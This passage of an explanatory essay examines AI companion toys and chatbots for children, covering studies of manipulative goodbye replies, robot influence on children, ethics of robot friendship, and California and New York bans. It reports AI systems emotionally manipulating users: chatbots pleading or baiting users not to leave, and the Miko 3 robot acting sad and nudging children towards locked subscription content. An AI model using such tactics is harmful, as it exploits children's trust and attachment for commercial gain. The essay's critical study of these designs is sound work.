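Subscriptions change a toy company's financial incentives. Miko charged $14.99 a month, or $99 a year, for extra games, videos and Disney and Mattel content. FoloToy was introducing a plan at $4.90 a month, and Curio had announced one too. A subscription company still pays for each reply, but it needs the child to want the toy when the bill arrives. It therefore profits more from attachment and regular use than from long sessions, and Miko's daily gems suit that business well.

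Miko's screen also promoted paid content. After each exchange it displayed four things the child could say next, and the fourth was sometimes "Please open Disney Stories" or "Please open Barbie Vlogger". Only subscribers could open these, but the robot suggested them to everyone. A child who read one aloud and found it locked would presumably go to a parent. The robot made no sad face here, but the suggestions served the maker by using the child to put pressure on the person who pays.

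Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) argues that companies can use what a child says to make a toy more lifelike and addictive, build a relationship and eventually sell things, and it cites Curio's planned subscription as an example. The plan establishes a motive but does not show that Curio does this, since the company described it as offering more customisation and early access to new features.

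### What adults do when a chatbot won't let go

The best measurements of how companions respond to goodbye with objections come from apps for adults. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular companion apps with 200 goodbyes each. An LLM played the user, made small talk for four exchanges and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

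In five of the apps, 37 per cent of the answers were manipulative, ranging from 14 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as Grok's "Ah, already?" did. The next most common implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, like Miko's sadness. None of the 200 answers from the sixth app, Flourish, was manipulative. Flourish is a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose.

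The 37 per cent depends on a broad definition, which includes remarks a polite host might make, such as "You're leaving already?" The same people also drew up the categories and applied them. The zero for Flourish is more informative, because it shows that a companion chatbot can say goodbye without pleading. It doesn't prove that the other companies planned their chatbots' pleas. Several of the apps offer millions of characters, many written by users, and a melodramatic character will say goodbye melodramatically. But the pleas appeared after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship.

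De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the pleas work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with an LLM companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A calm goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
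| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| A complaint at not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Pretending to grab the person's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 |

All five pleas kept people longer than the calm goodbye did. The one that aroused curiosity had by far the largest effect, and the needy one had the smallest. People who stayed did not report having expected to enjoy it. Curiosity explained the longest stays, and anger explained many of the extra messages. Guilt explained none of the difference, but De Freitas and colleagues note that people usually feel guilt in closer relationships than 15 minutes allows. A child who has slept beside a toy for six months might feel more guilt.

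Ordinary conversational habits probably explain some of the effect. Most of the pleas invite an answer, unlike the calm goodbye. A harmless question like "What are you doing tonight?" might also have kept people for a while, but the researchers did not test one. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations they read, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite, including one who told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too."

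In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to give up the app and complain about it to others, and needy or coercive lines had the strongest effect. This gives companies a commercial reason to avoid such tactics, but that reason is weaker for toys. An adult who hears a creepy line from an app can cancel it, whereas the person who pays for a toy may never hear what it says to a child in a bedroom.

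### Do children give in more easily?

In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) tested how far robots can sway people's answers to questions they should be able to get right. They borrowed a method from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people to judge the length of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Many people gave the group's answer at least some of the time.

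Vollmer and colleagues replaced the actors with three NAO robots called Snap, Crackle and Pop. They told 43 children aged seven to nine, at a primary school in Plymouth, that the task was an eye test. They randomly assigned 22 children to sit at a table with the robots and 21 to take the test alone. On each of 18 turns, the child looked at a line on a screen and picked the matching one from three others. The robots answered first, following a script, and on 12 turns all three gave the same wrong answer. Occasionally a robot looked at the child after speaking.

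On those 12 turns, the children with the robots made more mistakes than the children on their own. On the other six they did no worse, so the robots were not just distracting them. Of the robot group's wrong answers on the 12 turns, 74 per cent matched the robots'. Each turn offered two wrong lines, so careless mistakes would have matched about half the time. The 74 per cent is a share of the wrong answers, not the share of children who gave in.

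Sixty adults took the same test, 20 alone, 20 with three human actors and 20 with the robots. The actors influenced the adults towards wrong answers, but the robots had no detectable effect.

This is good evidence that seven-year-olds can be swayed by robots that adults ignore. But the study was small and took place in one school. It had no group of children sitting with child actors, so it can't show whether robots sway children as much as classmates do. The experimenter also treated the robots as fellow participants, which may have led the children to trust them. Vollmer and colleagues accept this, but point out that a robot at home also has some authority because an adult bought it. They ask whether a robot's product recommendations would persuade people better than ordinary advertising, and Miko's suggested phrases make this a practical question.

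Agreeing with robots about the length of a line is different from staying with a toy out of pity. The children in Plymouth were also older than many owners of AI toys, and they faced three robots that agreed with each other, while a child at home usually faces one. But the result limits what anyone can conclude from tests by adults. An adult tester who feels nothing when Miko covers its face can't infer from this how a child would feel.

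There still seems to be no published experiment on how long children stay after a toy objects to goodbye, or how they feel when they leave. In *Calling for Backup*, the 2026 experiment with the robot Simon, children had to cope with a rude robot, not a sad one. Goodacre and Gibson's team watched children hug Gabbo, but only for minutes at a time.

Children may also say goodbye less often than testers assume. Even among adults, De Freitas and colleagues found a goodbye in only 12 to 23 per cent of conversations with three chatbots. Plenty of four-year-olds drop a toy on the floor and run off, so it has no goodbye to respond to. If most children do this, the sad replies affect few of them, probably the politest or the most attached.

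### The case for a toy with feelings

Designers have good reasons to make a robot express feelings. When a robot acts sad because its tower has fallen, a child can practise comforting somebody and make mistakes without hurting anyone. Moxie's mentor story was based on this idea.

The defence holds for feelings that are part of a game. If a bear is sad because it has lost its hat, the child has a problem to solve and can stop playing at any time. But if the bear is sad because the child is leaving, the child can only cheer it up by staying. This also teaches empathy poorly, since children need to learn that they may leave a friend's house without doing anything wrong.

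A robot that expresses feelings might also keep a child practising. Learning words takes repetition, but the families who tried ELLA saw interest fade within eight days. A robot that says "I was hoping to hear how your story ends" could keep the child practising for another five minutes. However, a robot's warmth made hardly any difference in Konijn and colleagues' study.

A toy's pretence can serve the child, as when Moxie acted tired after a long session. The tiredness was as untrue as Miko's sadness and also bypassed the child's judgement, but it sent the child off to do something else. A rule that toys must always be truthful about themselves would favour Gabbo, which refused to be put to bed, over Moxie, and that seems backwards.

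Makers also say they have changed their products or put parents in charge. Miko told Giella that safety, privacy and parental control are at its core, and PIRG's finding of fewer protests supports the claim that it has improved. A Curio spokesperson told Education Week that "parent permission and control" are central to its products. But when Murray and colleagues paid for Miko's subscription in 2025 and set a limit of 30 minutes a day, the robot kept going after the time was up, because the limit covered only part of the phone app. The app also reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the testers had used the robot for more than an hour. A parent relying on those figures would not have noticed that a child was finding it hard to stop.

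### Telling a helpful design from an exploitative one

A quick check is to ask whether the maker would print the behaviour on the box. "Gets sleepy after 20 minutes" would help sell a robot, while "Gets upset when your child leaves" would put off most parents. The check catches designs that depend on parents not knowing about them, but parents disagree about what they want. In Common Sense Media's survey, most parents did not want an AI toy to act as a friend, but nearly one in five did. Some of those parents might like a robot that acts sad when their child leaves.

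The next step is to measure how often each toy objects to goodbye, which testers could do without involving a child. They could copy the method De Freitas and colleagues used on apps, saying goodbye to each toy 200 times in the words children use, including "I want to play with my friends". People who did not know which toy had given which reply would then judge the transcripts. If a toy never objected in 200 attempts, its true rate would very probably be below 1.5 per cent. Testers would also need video, because a transcript would not show Miko's frightened face.

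Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) repeats the rule of thumb that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy". Nobody can measure those percentages, but testers could record who ends each session and how many attempts it takes. A toymaker could design the toy to end the session at the first goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues used a list of 60 common expressions to recognise goodbyes in typed messages. A toy could use a similar list to recognise a child's goodbye, reply with one written by a person, and then stop listening. It would sometimes shut down by mistake, such as when a child says "bye-bye, spaceship" during a game, but the child could wake it again.

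To find out whether a particular design helps, researchers would have to compare children who have it with children who don't, because counting objections would not settle the question. A gentle "one more page?" is helpful if the children who hear it learn more and leave as happily as the others. If they only stay longer, and leave in a worse mood or skip other play, the design is exploiting them. The adults who talked to Jessie showed roughly this pattern, staying without expecting to enjoy it.

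Giving children a guilt-tripping toy for an experiment would be wrong. Researchers could instead remove the objections from half of a group of toys that already object to goodbyes, much as Meng and colleagues studied Qrobot by taking it away. A toymaker can do this with a software update. Miko's robot became less likely to protest between PIRG's two rounds of tests, so the company may already have records showing whether children played less afterwards and whether fewer parents renewed their subscriptions.

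## Whether it is wrong to give a child a robot friend

A software update could stop Miko 3 from looking frightened when a child leaves, but it would not settle whether a child should have a robot "best friend" at all. Philosophers and psychologists were already debating that question when robots could barely talk. Some think the answer depends on how the robot affects the child, while others think a false friendship is wrong even if the child is happy and unharmed.

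### Robot dogs and the duty to see clearly

Some researchers hoped that robot dogs such as Sony's AIBO could keep lonely older people company. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) that this would be unethical, even though the robots might well cheer their owners up.

Sparrow argues that a real pet is good company because it has experiences of its own. A dog can share a walk with its owner, and its pleasure when the owner comes home is real. A robot dog only imitates pleasure, so its owner can feel loved only by believing, perhaps without admitting it, that the robot loves them back. Sparrow thinks people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and that a company acts wrongly if it designs a robot to produce this false belief or can foresee that it will.

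To show that happiness isn't enough, he imagines a virtual reality machine that convinces bedridden people in a nursing home that they are going to parties and skiing. They would be delighted, but he thinks few people would accept this as an answer to their loneliness, even if the residents knew about the illusion and preferred it.

Sparrow's argument is less hostile to children's robots than it sounds. He finds that My Real Baby, a robotic doll with 15 "emotional states", raises no ethical problem that ordinary toys and television don't already raise. In his view, a robot given as entertainment is ethically comparable to a spinning top. Giving one becomes wrong when the giver hopes or foresees that somebody will treat it as a real companion. This makes the advertising important. Sony insisted that AIBO was "not a toy" and had "real emotions", and Miko's website promised a new best friend.

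A duty to oneself also suits a retired adult better than a four-year-old, whom nobody blames for having false beliefs. Adults would have to take on the duty instead, and they don't take it very seriously. American Scientist's *Child-Robot Interaction* (2020) points out that parents keep up the myth of Santa Claus and praise scribbles as art. But parents can drop the Santa story as soon as a child starts to doubt it, whereas a toy will keep saying it is a friend for as long as its maker's software makes it do so.

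### When pretending becomes deceit

Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) applied the deception argument to small children in *The crying shame of robot nannies*. They accept that children know they are pretending when they play with toys. A child who asks a teddy bear what it thinks also supplies the answer, and will say it is a game if asked. A puppet takes less imagination, but a child left alone with one soon finds that it does nothing. A robot keeps talking and moving when nobody is near it, so the child has less reason to see it as pretend.

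Sharkey and Sharkey don't conclude that every such illusion is wrong. They don't object to robots as toys or as a way to interest pupils in science. They think the illusion becomes harmful deceit when it lures a child into a false relationship or leads parents to overestimate the robot.

In a later paper, *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) add that people can be deceived even if nobody intends to deceive them. Toymakers designed baby dolls for children, but some people with dementia who are given the dolls come to believe they are holding real babies. A robot maker's good intentions therefore don't rule out deception. On this account, a deception is wrong because of the harm it does. Sharkey and Sharkey admit that the risks to children are speculative, because it would be unethical to test them by leaving children with only robots for company.

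The boldest reply denies that a robot's show of feeling is deceptive. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, points out that nobody can look inside another person's mind. His partner can judge whether he loves her only from what he says and does. If that evidence is enough between people, he sees no reason to demand more from a robot, such as a brain made of cells. In his view, a robot that behaved lovingly in every way, all the time, would deserve the same response as a loving person. Danaher also describes a milder position, from the robot ethicists Isaac and Bridewell, that it is acceptable for a robot to deceive people when this serves a greater good, including getting along smoothly.

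Danaher isn't writing about children, and his view supports toymakers less than it seems to. He requires a robot's signals to be complete and consistent. A robot that shows affection at one moment and acts against the person's interests at another may be a "false friend or conniving companion". Miko 3 told a tester that it would be very sad if the tester left, and it also suggested stories that only subscribers could open. Gabbo replied to a five-year-old's "I love you" with a reminder about guidelines. A small child is much less likely than an adult to notice such mismatches and stop believing in the affection.

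### The robot in the closet

The charge of deception depends on children believing something false. The best-known test of this is *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), in which 90 children met a humanoid robot and an adult then shut it away. Thirty of the children were 9, 30 were 12 and 30 were 15. The sessions took place in Seattle in 2007, according to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*.

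A hidden operator controlled Robovie, a wheeled robot. In 15 minutes it shook the child's hand, talked about coral, asked for help with a ball that was in its way, and complimented the child's shoes but wrongly called them orange. It asked for a hug, and 94 per cent of the children gave it one. Then, halfway through a game of I Spy, a second experimenter came in and told Robovie to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more.

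Robovie said this was not fair because it had not had enough guesses. The experimenter told Robovie that it was just a robot and that the game didn't matter to it. Robovie replied that the remark hurt its feelings, and at the closet door it said, "I'm scared of being in the closet."

Hardly any of the children said anything while this was going on. In the 50-minute interview that followed, 54 per cent said it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98 per cent for a person and zero for a broom.

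| Share of children who said that | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be their friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| They could trust Robovie with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Putting Robovie in the closet was wrong | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| Stopping Robovie's turn in the game was wrong | 70% | 93% | 57% |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% |
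| Robovie should have a vote in presidential elections | 53% | 27% | 20% |

The children gave Robovie some of the moral standing they gave a person. Most said it had feelings, but only one in seven said a person could not own it. When the interviewers asked whether it was alive, 38 per cent would not say yes or no, and one child called it "half living, half not". Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test of moral belief. A child had to say that putting Robovie or a person in the closet was wrong, that it would be wrong in a country where people did it all the time, and that the reason was unfairness or harm. By that test, 31 per cent held a moral view about Robovie and 74 per cent about a person.

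The script probably shaped these answers. Robovie had just told every child that it had feelings, and the study had no comparison group in which it went into the closet silently, so the study can't show how much of the belief came from the plea. Most children also didn't realise that a person at a computer was controlling the robot. When the interviewer mentioned another child who thought this, 81 per cent said that child was mistaken, so they were judging a machine that seemed far more capable than any robot of its day.

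### Do children mean it?

A theatre audience can pity King Lear without believing that anyone is suffering, and children might pity a robot in the same way. The difference between believing and imagining matters morally. In a doctoral thesis, Hornsby argues that people who believe they are friends with a robot are deluded, while people who only imagine it are playing a game.

Kahn and colleagues doubt that the children were playing, partly because the children kept to their answers through a long interview, even when the researchers challenged them. Severson, a member of the team, had tested the idea directly in her dissertation by asking children aged seven and ten whether they had to pretend that Pleo, a robot dinosaur, could feel their touch. Those who credited Pleo with feelings were not pretending, though she did find pretence when she asked about a stuffed dog.

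Younger children's answers are harder to interpret. Sharkey and Sharkey describe an experiment in which preschoolers met the robot dog AIBO and a stuffed dog. About two-thirds said that AIBO had mental states, but they said much the same about the stuffed dog, so their answers are weak evidence that they thought the robot had a mind. But the children treated the two differently. The researchers counted 184 occasions on which a child mistreated the stuffed dog and 39 on which a child mistreated AIBO.

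Telling children how a robot works may do little to change how they see it. Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who studies people's relationships with technology, helped introduce 60 children, none older than 13, to two early social robots, Cog and Kismet. In her account in Valley News, the children thought the robots were "sort of alive" and asked whether the robots loved them. When Kismet did not answer, according to Sharkey and Sharkey, children explained that it was deaf, ill, shy or asleep. Their view hardly seemed to change even after the researchers showed them how the robots worked.

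A child can know that Kismet is a machine and still feel that it is shy, which is a difficulty for one of UNICEF's proposals. In July 2025 the agency was updating its guidance on AI and children, and *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025) listed some of the recommendations. Chatbots should state plainly that they are not human, should not be designed to create emotional dependency, and should direct children who disclose a risk of harm to people who can help. The first rule is still worth having, since a toy that claimed to be alive would make matters worse.

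All these children met robots that predate LLMs, and there is much less evidence about the new toys. Firmino and Vosloo mention research in which children were more likely than adults to treat chatbots as human. The studies of Curio's toys recorded plenty of affection but did not establish what the children believed about the toys. An LLM toy could strengthen or weaken a child's belief that it has feelings, because its answer to "Do you have feelings?" depends on its instructions. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of children the same toy, instructed to say "I'm a toy and I don't have feelings" in one group and to change the subject in the other. They could then ask both groups Severson's question about pretending.

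Children's readiness to share secrets with the robot is the most worrying finding in the closet study, and on this point Danaher agrees with the critics. He objects far more to a robot that hides an ability than to one that shows feelings it doesn't have. He gives the example of a robot that turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording, which he calls betrayal. A plush toy that listens to a child's secret and saves it in an app for the parents comes close to this, even though the parents mean well.

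A child may tell a toy a secret about their parents, as Sharkey and Sharkey point out, and an app that lets the parents hear it is then the worst place for it. But forbidding toys to hear secrets would also have a drawback, because children may confide in a robot more readily than in a person. American Scientist describes a 2016 study in which children did so when interviewed about bullying. At a minimum, a toy could tell a child who starts to confide that adults can hear what it hears.

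### Who is missing from the room

Sharkey and Sharkey feared above all that robots would replace people. They quoted online reviews of a talking Hello Kitty robot marketed to parents short of time. One reviewer said it kept her 18-month-old occupied "for hours on end". Another was pleased that her son no longer asked to go to the park and "hardly even talks to me at all". Sharkey and Sharkey could not confirm that the reviews were genuine, and some read like parody.

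Their argument about how this might happen is more convincing than the reviews. Television holds a small child's attention for a while, but somebody still has to check on the child. A robot that could keep the child physically safe would remove that need. In *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics*, Noel Sharkey thought that children might then go without human contact for many hours a day, or perhaps for days.

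A robot would be a poor substitute for a carer because comforting a child requires knowing why the child is upset. A girl who cries over a lost toy may really be crying about the row her parents had last night. Sharkey and Sharkey argue that a robot that responds promptly but to the wrong thing could leave a small child with an insecure attachment, a bond with a carer whom the child can't rely on for comfort.

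Sharkey and Sharkey's evidence comes from extreme cases. In Romania, researchers randomly assigned children from orphanages to foster families or to continued institutional care, and those who stayed did far worse intellectually. In the psychologist Harry Harlow's experiments, baby monkeys clung to cloth-covered dummy mothers and explored more bravely when the dummy was there, but they grew up with serious social problems. Because these findings come from children and monkeys deprived of nearly all care, they are little help in judging how a robot affects a child who also has parents. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that occasional use may be no worse than a few hours of television.

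The robot toys on sale now can't stop a toddler climbing a bookcase, so no sensible parent would leave one in charge. They could still displace smaller parts of family life, such as the questions a child asks a parent at bedtime. The Qrobot trial offers a little evidence that they do, since most guardians said they did more with their child once the robot was gone.

*Interaction Studies* published the paper on robot nannies alongside a set of replies. In *Why robot nannies probably won't do much psychological damage*, Bryson (2010) thought that the two researchers overstated the danger. She also added a danger they had missed, that some children might come to prefer a robot because it is more predictable than a parent. The journal's contents list for *Volume 11, Issue 2* (2010) includes another reply, by Belpaeme and Morse, titled *Time will tell – why it is too early to worry*.

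A better reply is that the people a robot might replace are often absent. American Scientist notes that critics who are outraged by a child alone with a robot tend to overlook parents who can't put down their phones, and suggests that a robot's undivided attention could soften the effect of the parents' distraction. Sharkey and Sharkey concede that a robot would probably be better than nothing in a place like the Romanian orphanages, but they worry that the same argument will be used in any nursery or hospital that is short of money, where the real need is for more staff. Turkle similarly asked in Edge's *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* (2006) whether plans to give robots to children and old people make everyone less likely to look for other ways to care for them.

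Researchers could check this by following nurseries that buy robots and counting staff hours before and after. Neither worry applies to a robot that a person operates. Sharkey and Sharkey had no such objection to Huggable, the hospital bear, because it let carers talk to and hug children from a distance.

Children whom others leave out may have the most to gain from a robot friend. A boy who does not speak may need a minute to find the right picture on his tablet, and by then the other children have run off, whereas a robot can wait. Therapy trials suggest that some autistic children practise social skills well with a robot and an adult beside them. But the talking toys sold in shops depend on speech recognition, so they would be least useful to this boy. A robot that suited him perfectly might make it easier for him to avoid other children, as the Qrobot researchers suspected.

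### A friend with no needs

Human friends get bored, insist on their own game and go home angry, and children learn to deal with it. Sharkey and Sharkey worry that a child could come to prefer a companion that always listens, always agrees and puts up with selfishness. They quote Turkle, who describes such machines as offering "the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship". By 2023, when chatbots were being sold as companions, she was urging a hard line against using AI as a friend, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023).

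Firmino reached a similar view after a year of research on more than 100 AI companion apps, 11 of them in depth. She thinks constant acceptance and validation may hold back a child's ability to handle frustration and disagreement, and may foster dependency. Her evidence covers what the apps do, such as sending unprompted texts and describing their own emotions, but not how the children who used them fared.

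The standard philosophical objection, which goes back to Aristotle, is that the best kind of friendship requires shared concerns, honesty about oneself and rough equality, and a robot cannot offer them. An essay published by IEET, a technology ethics institute, sets out this argument but notes that friendships based on pleasure need much less. For example, a tennis partner could be lying about his job and his family, and the game would be just as enjoyable.

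In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, Danaher (2019) argues that robots could be even the best kind of friend, and that those who disagree should still accept them in lesser roles that complement human friendships. *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* treats friendship as a matter of degree, so a person could have some degree of friendship with a robot. For a child, the lesser roles are probably enough, since people don't expect a child's pet to share the child's concerns either.

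The harder question is what a child learns from a robot friend. Today's toys are a poor test of this because they are so bad at indulging children. Gabbo refused to be put to bed and couldn't hear interruptions, so a week with it would give a child plenty of practice at frustration. The worry is about future toys that are better at indulging children.

Kahn and colleagues describe a problem for designers and offer no easy answer to it. They imagine an eight-year-old whose robot looks after him each day after school. If the robot fetches his water and plays whatever he demands, he learns to give orders to something he calls a friend. If it objects, as Robovie did, it has to claim feelings and rights that it doesn't have.

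There may be a middle way. Robovie's first protest was that its turn had been cut short, which was true. Taking turns is a rule of the game, and a robot can insist on it without claiming to be hurt. Saying "It's my go now" would give the child some of the conflict that comes with playing with others. Unlike the pleas some toys make when a child says goodbye, it would still let the child stop playing whenever he likes.

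### Kicking the robot

Children also hit robots, sometimes in groups. American Scientist describes Shelly, a robotic tortoise that South Korean researchers designed to discourage this. Shelly lights up and dances when a child pets it gently, but pulls in its limbs and goes still for a while after a hard blow. Its designers hope that this will encourage kinder behaviour, but a child might instead learn only how to make this particular robot light up.

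People who worry about robot abuse may fear that it makes children crueller to others. Kahn and colleagues think some carry-over is likely and cite research on violent video games, though the findings in that field are disputed. More encouragingly, preschoolers in the AIBO experiment were much gentler with the robot than with the stuffed dog. Some rough handling may also be a way of testing whether the robot can feel, since a child who isn't sure has few other ways to find out.

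Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, argues that cruelty to a robot can be a vice in itself. His earlier paper held that nobody can be kind to a robot, any more than to a rock, because neither can receive kindness. Together, these views seem to imply that a child deserves blame for kicking a robot but no credit for hugging it, and the later paper's full title raises the question of how such an asymmetry might be explained. One possible explanation is that enjoying a robot's screams reflects badly on a person's character, whether or not anything is in pain. That seems fair for an adult but harsh for a five-year-old, who may only have been trying to turn the robot off.

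### If robots proved harmless

Sharkey and Sharkey judge deception by its effects, so their case would largely fail if researchers followed thousands of children into adulthood and found that those who had grown up with robot friends were as sociable, kind and secure as the rest. The fear that a robot friend teaches the wrong lessons about people would also prove largely unfounded.

Evidence that children are happy with robot friends would not answer Sparrow's objection, since the nursing home residents he describes were happy too. Turkle (2007) asks whether care and companionship are suitable tasks only for living creatures, which no trial could settle. Such evidence would not answer Danaher's charge of betrayal either, because a toy that secretly records a child has wronged that child even if nobody ever plays the recording.

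These surviving arguments are fairly narrow. Sparrow calls the duty he proposes a weak one and exempts robots that people treat as toys, so his argument counts against selling a robot as a true friend but hardly against a talking toy rabbit. The objection to hidden recording also applies to baby monitors and phones. For most parents, then, the decision depends on the arguments that need evidence, and there is almost no evidence about children under five.

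Finding that children with robot friends were lonelier would not refute Danaher either. He could still hold that the friendships were real, since a real friend can be bad for a child.

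## The bans in California and New York

California and New York have banned chatbot toys without waiting for that evidence. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed a four-year ban on 10 September 2026, and Kathy Hochul, New York's governor, signed a five-year ban on 24 November. The two laws define a chatbot toy differently, although news reports treat them as much the same. Some of the toys whose behaviour prompted New York's ban may fall outside it.

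### California: any toy that could be a companion

From 1 January 2027, California's SB 867 bans anyone from making, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a "companion chatbot", keeping one in order to sell it, or offering one to a retailer. The ban repeals itself on 1 January 2031. A family that already owns a Gabbo can keep it, but because the law applies to any person, a parent who sold it would break the letter of the law.

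According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), a toy is a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. Because of the "or", marketing alone is enough, so the law covers a toy advertised for three-year-olds even if its maker gives it a higher age setting. Legislators changed the age limit twice. In January the bill covered toys for children 12 and under, as Digital Policy Alert's *Bill prohibiting sale of toys with companion chatbots (SB 867)* (2026) records. By April it covered toys for anyone under 18, according to a fact sheet from its sponsor, the advocacy group Children Now (2026).

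California defines a companion chatbot, in wording taken from its earlier law on chatbots, as an AI system that people talk to in ordinary language, that gives adaptive, human-like replies, and that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Because the test is what the system can do, calling a toy a tutor does not exempt it. The definition also mentions human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship over several interactions, but the word "including" leaves it unclear whether these are examples or requirements. A toy that keeps no memory of the child from one day to the next would still be a companion chatbot if they are examples, but might not be if they are requirements.

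The definition leaves out bots for customer service or office work, and bots in video games that can discuss only the game. It also leaves out stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, as long as they don't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses. The video game exemption wouldn't cover Gabbo, because it has no screen and will talk about anything.

People enforce the ban by suing. In *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Senate Appropriations Committee expected claims for injunctions, actual or statutory damages, and lawyers' fees. SB 867 borrows its remedies from a chatbot law under which only people who have suffered an injury can claim, for at least $1,000 per violation. A parent could presumably count the price of the toy as an injury, but it would be much harder to show that the toy had made a child lonelier.

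### New York: three traits at once

New York's ban starts on 22 February 2027, ninety days after Hochul signed it, and expires five years later. It covers making, distributing, holding for sale and selling chatbot toys. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a chatbot toy as an "AI companion" built into or integrated with a "children's toy", and takes both terms from older laws.

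The term "children's toy" comes from a federal law on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on sale of certain products containing specified phthalates* defines it as a product the manufacturer designs or intends for a child 12 or younger to use in play. The manufacturer's age label counts only if it is reasonable, and officials must also consider the advertising and what shoppers commonly think the product is for. A plush rabbit labeled "16+" would probably still be a children's toy.

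"AI companion" comes from a New York law on chatbots. As the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) sets out, the system must be designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing three things:

- keeping information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation and encourage the user to continue
- asking unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response
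- sustaining a dialogue about matters personal to the user

An "and" joins the three, so a toy that does only two of them is not an AI companion.

The state's announcements were broader than this. *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026), a local news report, cites the governor's office as describing a ban on toys with built-in chatbots that hold conversations with children. Her office also cited tests in which some toys acted upset when a child had to leave, but acting upset is not one of the three traits. Miko 3's claim that it would be sad was about its own feelings, while the definition concerns questions about the user's feelings.

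Only the attorney general can enforce the ban. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed, and she can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation. A company that kept one toy on sale for 30 days would risk a $450,000 penalty. The text doesn't specify whether ten thousand units of that toy would count as one violation or ten thousand.

The ban applies to every person and business, but the section on enforcement by the attorney general refers only to an "operator", meaning somebody who operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy. Curio is plainly an operator of Gabbo, but it is less clear that a shop selling Gabbo is one. Hughes (2026), in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, reports that the law applies to online and physical retailers. A court might agree that a shop "provides" the chatbot, though a retailer would surely dispute this. A state may have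 trouble tracing a small toymaker overseas, so the ban's effect depends largely on whether shops are liable.

### Five devices under the two laws

Courts have not yet interpreted either ban. The table gives the most natural reading of each text for five kinds of device.

| Device | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Gabbo | Almost certainly banned | Doubtful |
| Miko 3 with its chatbot | Almost certainly banned | Depends on what it remembers and asks |
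| A coach like Moxie, with an LLM | Banned if it counts as a toy | Banned if it counts as a toy |
| A clinic's scripted NAO | Allowed | Allowed |
| ELLA, if somebody sold it | Doubtful | Probably allowed |

Gabbo is for children as young as three and holds open-ended conversations in the voice of a friendly character, so it fits California's definition about as clearly as any product could. In New York, the attorney general would have to show that it keeps information between sessions and asks children unprompted about their feelings. In London, though, when a boy told it "I'm sad," it cheerfully changed the subject.

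Miko 3's best defence would be its poor memory. A maker who wanted to keep selling in New York could go further and wipe the memory after every session. That would give it a much stronger case for being outside the ban there, and at least an argument in California, which would depend on how that word "including" is read. This would be a loophole, but wiping the memory also has advantages for privacy and safety. Miko told Giella that it shares New York's commitment to protecting children and is working to comply with state laws. Parents can already switch its chatbot off, so the company could also sell a version without one.

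Of the five, a coach like Moxie fits New York's definition best. It is designed to remember the child, ask how the child feels and talk about the child's life. Embodied, its maker, could argue that Moxie isn't a toy, since it was sold as a way to build social and emotional skills. But Moxie also had games, a backstory and big green eyes, and most shoppers would have taken it for something to play with. Neither law exempts education or therapy. New York's law therefore applies most clearly to a product meant to help children with their feelings, and may not cover a toy that ignores those feelings.

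The NAO in the DREAM clinics is outside both laws. It was not a chatbot, because it spoke lines that people had written and the child mostly answered by looking or moving. SoftBank also didn't design NAO mainly as a plaything for children. If a clinic added an LLM, only this second reason would still apply. That should be enough, because both laws define a toy by its design or marketing, and using a research robot for turn-taking games in therapy doesn't make it a toy.

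ELLA is the hardest case to classify. It looks like a toy, but it chats only for a few turns on a known topic. It is unclear whether that could meet a child's "social needs". ELLA does not seem to fit New York's definition, because it simulates a storyteller more than a lasting relationship.

The doubt about ELLA affects research as well as sales, because both states also ban manufacture. A Californian university that built ten such robots for a home study would be manufacturing them, and SB 867 has no exemption for research. New York's definition of an AI companion excludes systems for research assistance, but this describes tools that help people do research, not toys that researchers are studying. Prosecutors are unlikely to pursue a professor over ten robots, but a university's lawyers may still advise against the study.

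### A pause with no plan for the research

Supporters of both bans presented them as a way to gain time for further work. A press release from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe*, says the purpose is to let regulators develop safety rules. But SB 867 doesn't require any agency to write those rules, and it doesn't require any research.

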